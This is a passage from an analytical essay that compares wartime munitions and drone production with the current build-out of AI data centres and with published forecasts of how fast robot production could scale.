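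The German company Rheinmetall accounts for much of the increase. It made 70,000 shells in 2022 and later reached a rate of about 700,000 a year. Part of that growth came from buying a Spanish ammunition maker in 2023, which did not add to Europe's total output.

### Casings and the Mesquite plant

A complete howitzer round has a steel shell body filled with explosive, a fuze and a separate propelling charge. The scarcest part limits how many complete rounds an army can have, just as it limited the number of finished tanks in the Second World War.

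In 2022 General Dynamics was the only American maker of 155 mm shell bodies, and most came from a century-old plant in Scranton, Pennsylvania. The inspector general compared each plant's output of bodies with its goal:

| Shell bodies per month | Goal | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | About 10,000 |
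| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| Total | 101,000 | About 46,000 |

The largest gap was at Mesquite, a new plant that General Dynamics runs. ProPublica reconstructed what went wrong from internal documents and interviews with 36 people. General Dynamics proposed equipment from the Turkish company Repkon instead of copying Scranton's method of forging hot steel in large presses. Repkon's equipment squeezes spinning metal into shape and can in theory make shells of several calibres. Repkon also had a production line ready to ship, whereas General Dynamics would have had to buy traditional machinery piece by piece.

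But Repkon had designed the line for an older shell made from a different steel. Nobody had shown that it could make the newer model, and the Army never saw a complete line in operation. Congress had relaxed the rules on competitive bidding so the Army could sign quickly. The Army ordered three lines instead of the one General Dynamics had proposed. The factory opened in May 2024. Its machines cracked or misshaped the steel, and robot arms caught fire. The Army halted work on two of the lines in August 2025, and by the time of the inspector general's report in July 2026 the plant had not made any usable shells. It had cost $533 million by the Army's count.

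General Dynamics rejects ProPublica's account as misleading and told the inspector general that it had met or exceeded its requirements. The Army now plans for 20,000 shell bodies a month from Mesquite and expects other suppliers to make another 9,000 by December 2028.

The Army took this risk to save time, whereas American planners in 1942 had preferred simple tools to elaborate new ones. Rheinmetall's more conventional plant at Unterlüß, Germany, began test production about 15 months after groundbreaking. Fiorenza reports in *Rheinmetall opens 155 mm artillery shell plant in Unterlüß* that the company planned to make 25,000 shells there in 2025, 140,000 in 2026 and up to 350,000 a year from 2027. Even on that schedule, the plant would reach full output about three years after construction began, roughly as long as Ford needed at Willow Run.

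### Explosives, propellant and machinery

The Mesquite plant cannot explain the whole American shortfall. In March 2026 the other three plants were making about 10,000 more shell bodies a month than the Army was finishing as shells. Some of that gap may be ordinary delay between stages, but it suggests that shell bodies were not the only bottleneck.

Propelling charges were another constraint. Major General John Reim, who manages ammunition production for the American armed services, said in Breaking Defense's *Army ‘hitting stride’ with 155mm production* (2025) that the newer charges need a grade of nitrocellulose, an explosive made from cotton or wood fibre, that the United States cannot produce. It imports this grade from France, the Czech Republic, South Korea and Canada. The Army got around the shortage by reviving an older charge that uses a different grade, and it opened two new plants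 to make charges. Roaten had already reported in 2024, in *Energetics, propellants limiting factor for army munitions goals despite funding*, that production of explosives and propellants was slow to start up.

Most American ammunition plants date from the Second World War, and few firms make the machinery needed to replace them. Those firms have long order backlogs, so even a fully funded factory may have to wait for equipment. New production lines must also pass safety and performance tests. The Ingersoll plant in Canada was still ramping up to full production a year after it officially opened.

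Money was not especially scarce, but it moved slowly through the contracting system. Congress had provided $5.5 billion for ammunition production by October 2025, and Reim estimated that about 95% of the money his office received went to 155 mm shells. But the Army did not award a $635 million contract for a new artillery complex in Iowa until August 2025, three and a half years after the invasion (Chambers, 2025, *Army invests $635M in cutting-edge artillery ammunition production facility*).

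Concentrating on one product also left others behind. The contractor for the US Army's new 120mm tank shell had delivered 1.5% of the rounds due between 2021 and 2026 (Peck, 2026, *Production delays snag the US Army’s new 120mm tank shell*). More shells mean more firing, which wears out howitzer barrels. The government has a single plant for these barrels, and Pentagon officials worry that it cannot keep up with demand (Peck, 2026, *US Army seeks manufacturers for 155mm howitzer barrels amid boost in demand*). In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that the Pentagon had no overall plan linking munitions production and funding to what the forces need (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon lacks ‘overarching plan’ for munitions production, watchdog warns*).

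### Long-term orders

A shell factory can take decades to pay for itself, and an ammunition maker has few customers apart from governments. A firm that builds a new plant for one or two years' orders therefore takes a large risk, of the kind American aircraft makers feared before the Second World War. Governments can reduce the risk by helping to pay for factories or by promising longer orders. A 2023 EU regulation provided for €500 million to help ammunition plants expand and to relieve bottlenecks by 2025, according to OSW's *ASAP* (2023), an analysis by a Polish state think tank. The US Army has awarded its first multi-year contract for 155 mm shells, according to Defense Daily's *Army Awards First Multi-Year For 155mm Ammo*.

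In November 2026 France ordered 50,000 shells from the arms maker KNDS. Under the same order, KNDS is to expand one plant's capacity from 60,000 shells a year to 150,000 by 2029, according to Großwald's *France Orders KNDS to Raise 155mm Shell Output to 150,000 a Year* (2026).

Elsewhere in Europe, demand has begun to limit expansion before the planned factories are finished. Germany's draft budget cuts ammunition purchases from €11 billion in 2026 to €9.6 billion in 2027, although total defence spending is rising, according to LB.ua's *Germany plans to cut ammunition spending in 2027, Bloomberg reports* (2026). In July 2026 Rheinmetall (2026) still aimed to make 1.5 million shells a year by 2030. By late November it had lowered that target to about one million, according to Großwald's *Signal No. 199 · Rheinmetall’s shell plan* (2026). GAU's *Rheinmetall’s planned 155 mm factory in Ukraine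 faces shutdown* (2026) reports that a shell plant Rheinmetall planned in Ukraine also faces closure, after more than two and a half years without making a shell.

### Ukrainian drones

Most of the drones Ukraine makes are small "first-person view" (FPV) aircraft, which a pilot steers through video goggles and usually crashes into the target. Each has a frame, four electric motors, a battery, a camera, a radio and a few circuit boards. Chinese factories were already making these parts in huge numbers for hobby and commercial drones. A workshop could buy the parts, solder them together and attach an explosive charge, so it could expand by adding workbenches and people.

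Ukrainian officials say the country made more than 300,000 drones in 2023. President Volodymyr Zelensky set a goal of one million for 2024, and the country made about 2.2 million. That is a sevenfold increase in a year, while American munitions output grew by a factor of 4.4 in 1942. The defence ministry then planned to buy about 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025.

The surge was smaller in economic terms than these counts suggest. An FPV drone costs a few hundred dollars, so a million of them cost less than one large warship. The totals also combine cheap drones with expensive long-range ones, and many FPV drones miss or are jammed. Still, within months the army had a substitute for some of the shells it lacked, without waiting for a new factory.

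By mid-2025 money had become the main limit on Ukraine's drone production. In June, Zelensky said Ukraine could make more than eight million drones a year but had funding for far fewer. The supply of parts is also vulnerable. China has restricted exports of some drones and components since 2023. Ukrainian firms have begun to make more of their own frames, motors and electronics, but replacing the remaining imports would require the kind of specialized factories they avoided at first. Attack drones also need explosives, which shell makers need too.

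### Russia as a middle case

Russia has given its arms industry much higher priority than Western countries have, but it has not mobilized as fully as the Soviet Union did. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service estimates that Russian factories made about seven million artillery shells, mortar rounds and rockets in 2025. About 3.4 million of these were howitzer shells, the closest equivalent to Western 155 mm shells. Russia's howitzer shell output exceeds the combined American and European rate of roughly 2.5 million a year, even if the official European figure is correct. An older-model Russian 152 mm shell costs the army about €1,050, and a similar Western shell costs several times as much.

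The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that Russia spent about 7% of its GDP on its military in 2024. This is high for a modern economy but far below the 61% Harrison estimates for the Soviet Union in 1942. Like the United States in the 1940s, Russia at first expanded military production and total output together. Its GDP grew by more than 4% in both 2023 and 2024, according to official statistics.

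Russia's economy then ran short of workers. Unemployment fell to just over 2% as the army and arms plants competed with civilian employers for men and pushed up wages. Consumer prices rose 9.5% during 2024, and the central bank raised its main interest rate to 21%. Inflation eased to 5.6% in 2025, but GDP growth fell to about 1%. Russia ran short of workers at a much lower military burden than Britain had in 1943, partly because the government did not ration civilian goods or close civilian factories to release labour.

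### Existing parts and specialized plant

Drone production grew faster than shell production, and the simplest explanation is where the parts came from. Ukrainian firms assembled drones from components that other industries already mass-produced. Shell makers needed presses, propellant works and filling plants, which have few civilian uses, so they had to wait for new ones to be built before they could greatly increase output.

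Russia also makes shells in large numbers, which complicates this explanation. It inherited ammunition plants from the Soviet Union, and its government was willing to fund and staff them during a long war. The need for specialized plant therefore slows growth most in countries that start with little of it. Priority also matters, because Ukraine was fighting for survival and its army would use almost any drone that worked, while Western governments were mainly supplying an ally and refilling their own stocks.

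The drone surge also depended on a spare supply of parts abroad. Ukraine could buy millions of motors because it was a small customer in a large Chinese market. A country trying to build far more drones, or much larger machines, could exhaust the existing supply and would then have to build component factories.

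## AI data-centre and chip investment compared with wartime procurement

Like Ukraine's drone surge, the American AI build-out gets most of its equipment from factories abroad. Spending on American data centres and the computing equipment inside them has reached about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, according to *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026). Furman assumes that imports make up three-quarters of the increase since mid-2024, and thinks the true share could be higher.

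Company accounts show a similar scale. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta invested more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That also comes to $840 billion a year, but the match is a coincidence, because the company totals include data centres in other countries and Amazon's warehouses, and exclude every other firm that builds data centres in the United States.

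### Growth rates then and now

The four companies expect to invest $720–740 billion in 2026. This is nearly three times the level of two years earlier (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). The chip-maker Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion in November, double that of a year earlier (Xinhua, 2026, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*).

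| | Annual multiplier | Months to double |
|---|---|---|
| American munitions, 1942 | 4.4 | 6 |
| American munitions, 1943 | 1.9 | 13 |
| Nvidia's revenue, year to autumn 2026 | 2.0 | 12 |
| Four companies' investment, year to third quarter of 2026 | 1.8 | 14 |
| Four companies' investment, 2024–26 average | 1.7 | 16 |

AI investment is growing about as fast as American munitions output did in 1943, but much more slowly than in 1942. The comparison is rough because the munitions figures are at constant prices and the AI figures are in current dollars. If each dollar buys more computing power than it did a year ago, the quantity of computing is growing faster than spending.

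Munitions growth slowed every year after 1942, whereas AI investment has sped up. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) adds Oracle to the four firms and finds that their combined investment rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025, or roughly 33% a year. Forecasts for 2026 exceed $800 billion, about double the 2025 figure. Growth may slow in 2027, when Fitzgerald thinks the original four are likely to spend a trillion dollars, only about 37% more than in 2026.

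### What 10% and 40% of GDP would mean

American GDP was running at $33.0 trillion a year in the third quarter of 2026, according to Equibles' *Gross Domestic Product (GDP)*. The table applies wartime and forecast shares of GDP to that figure.

| | Share of GDP | Dollars a year at 2026 GDP | Doublings from $840 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre spending now | 2.5% | $0.84 trillion | – |
| Van Nieuwerburgh's forecast average, 2025–32 | 3.6% | $1.2 trillion | 0.5 |
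| Aircraft procurement at its wartime peak | 10% | $3.3 trillion | 2 |
| All military spending in 1944, roughly | 40% | $13.2 trillion | 4 |

Van Nieuwerburgh expects companies to invest $10.3 trillion over eight years, a larger share of GDP than the US canal, railway, electrification, highway or telecommunications booms. This investment would still be small by wartime standards. The eight-year total equals about 31% of one year's GDP, while the United States spent 43% of its GDP on the military in 1943 alone.

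The two wartime percentages have different bases. Aircraft spending was about 10% of *prewar* GDP, while the 40% for military spending is a share of the much larger GDP of 1944. Military spending in 1944 was around 70% of 1940 GDP, and the same share of today's GDP would be $23 trillion.

If spending kept growing by 84% a year, it would reach 10% of GDP in about two and a half years and 40% in about five. This assumes GDP grows by 6.2% a year in current dollars, the third-quarter rate in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). But in one of Furman's scenarios for continued expansion, spending rises by only half a percent of GDP each year, and at that pace it would take 15 years to reach 10%.

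The US economy also has much less slack than it had in 1940. Furman notes that the Federal Reserve already considers it to be at full employment. If GDP could not rise and net imports stayed the same, the resources would have to come from other spending. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres is 16.1% of GDP. Raising investment in those three categories to 10% of GDP would take nearly half of this other investment. Raising it to 40% would take all of it and another 21% of GDP, equivalent to almost a third of household consumption, which is about twice as deep as Britain's wartime cut in consumption.

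The data centres built with this spending would also need a huge amount of electricity. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion, so $3.3 trillion would pay for about 80 gigawatts a year and $13.2 trillion for about 320. By Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, a continuous demand of 80 gigawatts would equal that of 68 million average American households.

A build-out of this kind could not keep adding machines for long on a fixed budget. Google says about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure goes on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. If a country spent the same amount on such equipment every year, by the seventh year it would only be replacing worn-out machines, though the replacements would be more powerful.

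### Lead times for chips and power

A data centre needs chips, memory, a building and electricity at the same time, just as a tank needs a hull, an engine and a gun. In Van Nieuwerburgh's example of a typical 200-megawatt campus, the computing equipment costs $5.6 billion, the building $2.2 billion and the additional power infrastructure $0.4 billion. A shortage of power equipment, which makes up about 5% of the cost, can therefore leave the rest of the campus idle.

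Some of these inputs take years to expand. The examples below date from before 2026, and the waits may have changed since.

| Input | Time needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chip plant | About 3.5 years from construction to volume output | TSMC's first plant in Arizona, 2021–24 |
| Memory plant | Nearly 5 years from groundbreaking to planned first output | Micron's plant in Idaho, 2022–27 |
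| Large gas turbine | About 3 years' production already sold | GE Vernova at the end of 2025 |
| Large power transformer | About 2.5 years from order to delivery | Average in mid-2025 |
| Grid connection for a new power plant | Nearly 5 years from request to operation | Typical American project completed in 2023 |
| Electrician | 4–5 years | Usual American apprenticeship |

The transformer figure comes from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie and the grid figure from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Many of these waits can overlap, so a developer who orders everything at the start might finish in three to five years, which is no faster than Willow Run, which took about three. A developer can avoid part of the wait for the grid by generating power on site, but must then wait for turbines or find another source.

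Wartime managers coped with the shortage of craftsmen by dividing complicated jobs into simple ones. Data-centre builders can similarly reduce the need for skilled labour on site by having factories assemble electrical and cooling units before delivery, but workers still have to make the transformers and connect the high-voltage lines.

Recent company reports suggest that physical capacity is already limiting growth. Microsoft cut its planned 2026 investment by $5 billion, only about 3% of the total, because other firms were late in delivering capacity. Amazon's cloud business says it is sold out into 2028, according to Second Order by TKN's *Hyperscalers Stack* (2026).

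Money may also become a limit. In the year to September, the four companies had $62 billion left after investment, 70% less than a year earlier, and in the latest quarter Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more than their operations brought in. The companies increasingly rely on leases, joint ventures and debt. Meta, for example, will put up only 20% of the $41 billion cost of two data-centre projects and rent the buildings. Under the Defense Plant Corporation's leases in the 1940s, taxpayers carried the risk that a plant would stand idle after the war. Today private investors and lenders carry most of the comparable risk for data centres, and they can stop funding new projects if they expect AI revenue to fall short.

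### Which factories could convert

Car plants could switch to tanks and aircraft engines in 1942 because these products all need metal cutting, presses and assembly lines. Advanced chips require clean rooms and highly specialized machines, so a car plant cannot make them. The most useful factories to convert are those that already make chips. Memory makers can move production from ordinary memory to the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, but every wafer they move reduces the supply of memory for phones and laptops.

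Other plants can make the equipment around the chips:

- **Server assembly.** In 2025 the electronics maker Foxconn and the investor SoftBank planned to produce data-centre equipment at a former General Motors car plant in Lordstown, Ohio.
- **Batteries.** In December 2025 Ford said it would convert a Kentucky factory, built for electric-car batteries, to make storage batteries for data centres and the grid. It expected to begin deliveries in late 2027, so even this fairly close switch would take about two years.

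Many older data centres would also need extensive refitting to house AI servers. Older server racks often drew 5–10 kilowatts each, according to Van Nieuwerburgh, whereas current AI racks can draw well over 100 kilowatts and increasingly need liquid cooling.

### Signs of a squeeze on other buyers

The clearest evidence of a squeeze is in memory chips. In November 2025 Samsung raised the prices of some memory chips by up to 60% compared with September. The next month Micron announced it would stop selling memory directly to consumers under its Crucial brand so it could supply larger customers in faster-growing markets. For people building their own computers, the effect resembled a small version of the wartime bans on civilian goods, although no government ordered it.

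The evidence on whether data centres raise electricity prices is mixed. In the PJM power market, which covers all or part of 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C., the price of guaranteed generating capacity rose more than ninefold between the auctions for 2024/25 and 2025/26. The market's independent monitor attributed most of the cost to data centres. But a 2025 study led by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that retail prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew more between 2019 and 2024, because utilities could spread the fixed costs of the grid over more sales. New customers can lower average bills while the grid has spare capacity, but raise them once utilities have to build more.

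Other kinds of investment have weakened. According to Furman, private investment outside computing and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Over the past year, factory construction fell 22% after adjusting for costs, and office and warehouse construction each fell 13%. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) adds that housing investment remains weak. McKinsey's *The AI boom hasn't revived US investment (yet)* finds that data-centre investment tripled in the three years after ChatGPT's release, while total productive investment stayed flat as a share of GDP.

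These falls could have happened without AI investment drawing resources away. Remote work had already reduced demand for offices, and factory construction was coming down from a boom that government subsidies had encouraged. Falling construction elsewhere also frees workers for data centres, which is evidence against a general shortage of building labour, though electricians could still be scarce in some places. Consumer prices rose at an annual rate of only 2.1% in the third quarter and consumer spending increased, so households as a whole were not giving up goods as British households did during the war.

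Imports help to explain why the squeeze has been mild, but they also make it harder to see. Furman uses the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that the build-out added spending worth 1.3% of GDP but raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because about one percentage point of the spending went abroad. Including the rise in share prices that accompanied the boom, the effect was about 0.6%. In the model, higher interest rates held back housing.

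AI imports have surged during the boom, but the overall American trade balance has hardly changed because the rest of the trade deficit shrank. The United States therefore did not obtain more from the rest of the world on net, whereas foreign equipment did add to Britain's resources in 1940. Americans either bought fewer other foreign goods or sold more of their own abroad, which left less for other buyers in the United States.

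### Priority powers

The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the US president make companies accept orders for national defence and fill them before others. These orders are rated DO or DX, and DX orders take precedence. If officials gave DX ratings to every AI order, they would repeat the priorities inflation of 1941. The Act also lets the president allocate materials directly, which is closer to the Controlled Materials Plan.

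Recent use of the Act has relied on money instead of compulsion. In April 2026 President Donald Trump issued five orders under section 303, which covers support for domestic industry. One of them, *Presidential Determination No. 2026-10* (Federal Register, 2026), applies to grid equipment and its supply chains. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Energy Department can now offer grants, loans and purchase commitments. The orders do not directly require companies to do anything, according to Foley & Lardner's *Defense Production Act Determinations Could Reshape Domestic Energy and Infrastructure Strategy*.

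The orders would help data centres only indirectly, by increasing the supply of power equipment, and they are slow to take effect. President Joe Biden had already used the same section for transformers in 2022 (White House, *Memorandum on Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303*), but nearly four years later the trade magazine ENR reported that officials still cited shortages and long waits for grid equipment. In October 2026 the Energy Department turned to Defense Production Act funds for grid improvements as an earlier infrastructure grant ran out (Boudreau, 2026, *DOE turns to defense funds to squeeze more from power grid*).

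In October 2023, Biden also used the Act to gather information about AI itself, ordering developers of the most powerful models to report on their training and safety tests. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Other emergency measures could slow the build-out. An October 2026 order allows a power distributor to move large customers onto back-up power to prevent blackouts, according to *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026). In such an emergency, homes would have priority over data centres for grid power. An August order restricts imports of grid equipment on security grounds, and lawyers quoted in Law360's *Trump Foreign Equipment Order Perplexes Power Cos* think it could make power projects slower and more expensive.

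The Defense Production Act also gives the president little power over chip and memory plants in Taiwan and South Korea. American buyers can secure supply from those plants mainly by paying early. Google alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, more than the four largest companies together plan to invest this year. The purchases are spread over several years, and Google separately reports $152 billion of leases and other obligations. A company that reserves a supplier's output years ahead gets much of the benefit of a priority rating, while smaller buyers have to wait.

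## Forecasts of robot production based on wartime growth

Few general-purpose robots do useful work yet, so forecasters can't project their growth from a recent record, as they can with data-centre spending. Several forecasters have instead used Second World War production to estimate how fast robot output could grow. *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, compares a sudden build-up of robots with American bomber production, which went from nothing to one bomber an hour in three years, according to TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 Scenario* (2025). The bomber figures describe a single plant, Willow Run.

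Denain and Rivière (2026) use a wider set of cases in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research organization Epoch AI. They suppose that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work, so that demand is almost unlimited and money is plentiful.

### Epoch AI's wartime multipliers

Denain and Rivière compare the annual multiplier before and after six sudden increases in demand. The last column is the multiplier after the increase divided by the multiplier before it.

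| Product | Multiplier before | Multiplier after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighters, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| American and European shells, war in Ukraine | About 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| FPV drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |

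They conclude that in the most comparable cases, demand shocks raised the multiplier by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. Synthetic rubber is far above that range and drones are slightly below it.

Manufacturers made about 81,000 quadrupeds (four-legged robots, mostly for inspection and security) in 2025, and output was doubling every 10 months, or growing by a factor of 2.3 a year. Multiplying 2.3 by the wartime factors of 1.4 and 2.2 gives 3.2 and 5.1, which means output would double every 5 to 7 months. For established products such as robot arms and robot vacuum cleaners, whose output now takes several years to double, the study estimates a doubling time of 10 to 16 months.

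Denain and Rivière then suppose the shock arrives at the end of 2027, when factories would be making about 500,000 quadrupeds and 200,000 humanoids a year. After three years at the higher multipliers, output would reach 15–60 million quadrupeds and 10–30 million humanoids a year.

### Problems with scaling the multiplier

The range of 1.4 to 2.2 is based on four cases. If it included all six, the doubling time for quadrupeds could be anywhere between 3.5 and 8 months.

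The arithmetic also involves a choice. Multiplying the annual multiplier by a fixed factor adds a fixed number of doublings a year, however fast the industry was growing before. A factor of 1.4 adds about half a doubling a year, and a factor of 2.2 adds slightly more than one. A forecaster could instead ask by what factor the number of doublings a year increased. It rose 4.6-fold for American fighters, 2.3-fold for Soviet tanks and 1.6-fold for American tanks. The two methods give very different results for robots:

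| Months for output to double | 2025 trend | Multiplier scaled by 1.4–2.2 | Doublings a year scaled by 1.6–4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrupeds | 10 | 5–7 | 2–6 |
| Robot arms | 98 | 10–20 | 21–62 |

The wartime cases do not show which method is better. American tanks and synthetic rubber both reached a multiplier of about 4.5, although tank output had been growing quickly before the shock and rubber output had barely been growing. Growth after a shock may therefore depend little on growth before it. If so, it would be a mistake to scale up the current trend for robots by either method.

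Average multipliers also hide how uneven wartime growth was. Soviet output of tanks and self-propelled guns rose 3.7-fold in 1942 and did not grow in 1943. American munitions output grew 25-fold between 1940 and 1943, its fastest three years, and then nearly levelled off. The quadruped scenario has output growing faster than that, by 30- to 120-fold in three years. Part of the wartime slowdown was a choice, since armies eventually had enough of some weapons, and buyers might keep wanting more robots for longer.

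Humanoid production is also hard to forecast because it starts from such a small base. Factories made only about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, when output was doubling every six months. Denain and Rivière consider this trend unreliable because most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. They assume that the doubling time lengthens to nine months by the end of 2027. If it lengthened to 18 months, the same calculation would give roughly 2–9 million humanoids a year in 2030 rather than 10–30 million.

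The drone multiplier of 1.32 is far too low for Ukraine, where drone output rose about sevenfold in 2024. Ukraine's boom in small attack drones began only in the summer of 2023, according to ChinaTalk's *How Ukraine Scaled to Millions of Drones*. The row probably covers drones of every kind, although the table labels it as world production of FPV drones. Denain and Rivière estimate that world output of all drones is 16 million a year and doubles every 33 months, which is an annual multiplier of 1.29.

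If the table used Ukrainian figures, drones would be one of the fastest cases instead of the slowest. But the slower world figure may be the better guide to robots, because Ukraine got parts from China, whereas the world as a whole has no outside supplier.

### Factories and precision gears

Denain and Rivière check their wartime scenario against the factories and parts that robots would need. With unlimited funding, a new robot factory might take 6–9 months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Refitting an American car plant might take 6–10 months. Much of 2028 would therefore go into building capacity, leaving about two years of fast growth before the end of 2030.

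Making 10 million humanoids a year would require few workers by wartime standards. The estimate is based on a plant where the robot maker Agility hopes to produce 10,000 humanoids a year. It assumes that the plant will achieve 60% of that, or about 0.09 humanoids per square foot each year. Producing 10 million would then require 110 million square feet, or about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building these would take about 40,000 workers, and running them another 40,000 to 120,000. By comparison, American shipyards alone employed 1.72 million people in December 1943. However, the Agility plant now makes only 150–500 humanoids a year, far below the 6,000 on which the estimate depends.

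Precision gears called reducers are a tighter limit. An electric motor spins fast but with little force, and a reducer converts this into the slow, strong movement that a knee or an elbow needs. The humanoid in the study has six planetary reducers, as well as reducers of other types. The world makes about three million planetary reducers a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if all of them were used for that. Robots with very dexterous hands could need at least three times as many reducers.

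Reducers do not require the clean rooms that chips do, and Denain and Rivière think output could grow 10- to 30-fold after a demand shock. That would itself be a surge on the scale of American munitions, so the limit on robots depends on a second forecast of rapid growth. Allowing for both factories and parts, they arrive at lower figures than the wartime multipliers alone would suggest:

| Output by the end of 2030, millions a year | From wartime multipliers | Clearly achievable | Plausible |
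|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 10–30 | 1.5–3 | 5–10 |
| Quadrupeds | 15–60 | 2–5 | 8–15 |
| Drones | 150–600 | 100–200 | 300–500 |

Even the lowest forecast for humanoid robots is nearly 100 times output in 2025. But the wartime cases do little to support that forecast, because the estimates for factories and gears determine the result.

### Converting car factories

Todd makes a much higher estimate in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, starting from the wartime conversion of car plants to aircraft and tanks. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, weighing roughly 1,500 kg each, or 135 billion kg in all. A humanoid robot weighs about 80 kg. If converted car factories could produce half that total weight in robots, they would make about 840 million a year, which Todd rounds to a billion. Todd suggests reaching this output might take less than five years.

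Weight is a poor measure of how hard humanoids are to make, because they pack many motors, gears and sensors into a small body. Denain and Rivière find that car factories make about 0.1 cars per square foot of floor space a year, close to their figure for humanoids. At that rate, converting every car factory in the world would yield about 80 million humanoids a year, a tenth of Todd's estimate. A billion humanoids would also need about 2,000 times the present output of planetary reducers.

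The speed of growth is as doubtful as the total. Growing from Todd's starting figure of 10,000 robots a year to a billion in five years would require output to rise tenfold every year. American synthetic rubber production grew that fast only in 1943, and American munitions production as a whole never did. Converting existing factories could produce a sudden jump, because the buildings and workers are already there, but American car companies took until 1943 to add much to aircraft output.

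Todd acknowledges that a shortage of some part could hold up production and asks for advice from people who know manufacturing. If nobody could convert the car factories and output only doubled every year, reaching a billion would take 17 years. Todd guesses that superintelligent AI could make the expansion two to ten times faster than historical experience suggests.

### Robots that build robots

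The weapons of the 1940s did not help to make more weapons. A finished bomber needed a crew, fuel and repairs, so it added to the demand for labour. Machine tools came closest to reproducing themselves, but each one still needed someone to operate it. The surges in production therefore depended on a limited supply of people, and Britain reached that limit in 1943.

A robot that can do factory and construction work can help build more robots. If 1,000 robots and their factories can produce another 1,000 in a year, and all the robots are used to expand production, there will be 2,000 after one year and about a million after ten. Robots that work in kitchens and hospitals instead don't increase the next year's robot output.

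Denain and Rivière leave this process out of their estimates, but it is central to Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note that divides future growth into three stages.

Before robots are good enough to replace manual workers, AI could direct human labour by watching people through cameras and sensors and telling them how to work better. Forethought estimates that this could double output per worker, that better-run firms could triple output, and that office workers moving into manual jobs could double the manual workforce. Together these changes would multiply output by 12, which Forethought rounds to about 10.

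The wartime record contains no gain of this size across a whole economy. Output per worker in Soviet arms plants tripled in four years, partly through longer hours, but fell in the rest of Soviet industry. Extra workers also need machines, and by Gordon and Krenn's estimates American factories had none to spare by late 1941.

A Forethought note uses two methods to estimate how quickly robots and their factories could double in number. The first starts with American manufacturing, which each year produces value equal to about half its physical capital, so it would take about two years to reproduce that capital. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less. The second starts with a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year, because it works around the clock and outperforms an average worker. The robot would pay for itself in five months, but including the cost of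 rapidly building new factories raises the estimate to about a year. The note's main text gives a doubling time of around a year, although the final estimate in an appendix is "a few years".

**Faster growth and nanotechnology.** As manufacturers gain experience, each robot should become cheaper to build, so the stock could double sooner. Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings of the stock, and the first three take a year each, the next three take 18 months in total and the three after that take nine months. The stock then grows 512-fold in just over five years. Eventually, the number of very small machines might double in days or weeks. Forethought bases this on how fast animal populations grow, since rat populations can double in about six weeks and fruit fly populations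 in days.

Wartime cost data give less reason to expect such rapid acceleration. At the rates Lafond and colleagues found, unit costs would halve after 17 doublings of experience, contract prices after about ten, and labour hours after four or five. Only the figure for labour hours falls within Forethought's range. AI engineers might learn more from each robot than wartime engineers learned from each tank, but we cannot tell from the historical record how much more.

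### Binder's input-output estimate

Forethought's calculation covers manufacturing but not the mines and power stations that supply it. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, includes them by using official tables of what each American industry buys from the others. Binder assumes that AI and robots can do all the work but that production methods otherwise stay the same, and calculates from the tables how fast the economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made.

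The estimate is again that the entire physical economy would double about every year, or every 20 months if half of output went to people instead. American munitions output doubled faster than that in 1942, but American GDP grew by about 12% a year during the war. The forecast growth could also continue after every available human worker had a job.

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's longer series on the subject, includes a wartime-style case in which every plant runs day and night except for maintenance. American aircraft plants never came close to this. In late 1942, they used only about half of their round-the-clock capacity. Robots could work the night shifts, but most factories would need enough materials and power to run overnight.

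The American economy would first have to make much more of what growth requires, raising machinery from 1.1% of output to about 17%. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that, with construction delays included, electricity generation would take about four years to double even if nearly all plants worked continuously, and about two more years to double again.

Binder also finds that reusing existing buildings and equipment would speed up this transition by a few months at most. Much of the capital that fast growth does not need is housing, which can't be used as robot factories, and most of the rest makes things people still want. Manufacturers might still convert car plants to robot production quickly, but the finding implies that this would do little to relieve the shortage of power and machinery that limits the wider economy.

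### Critics who expect slower or faster growth

All these estimates start from the point when robots can do the work, and none predicts when that will be. According to an introduction to Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

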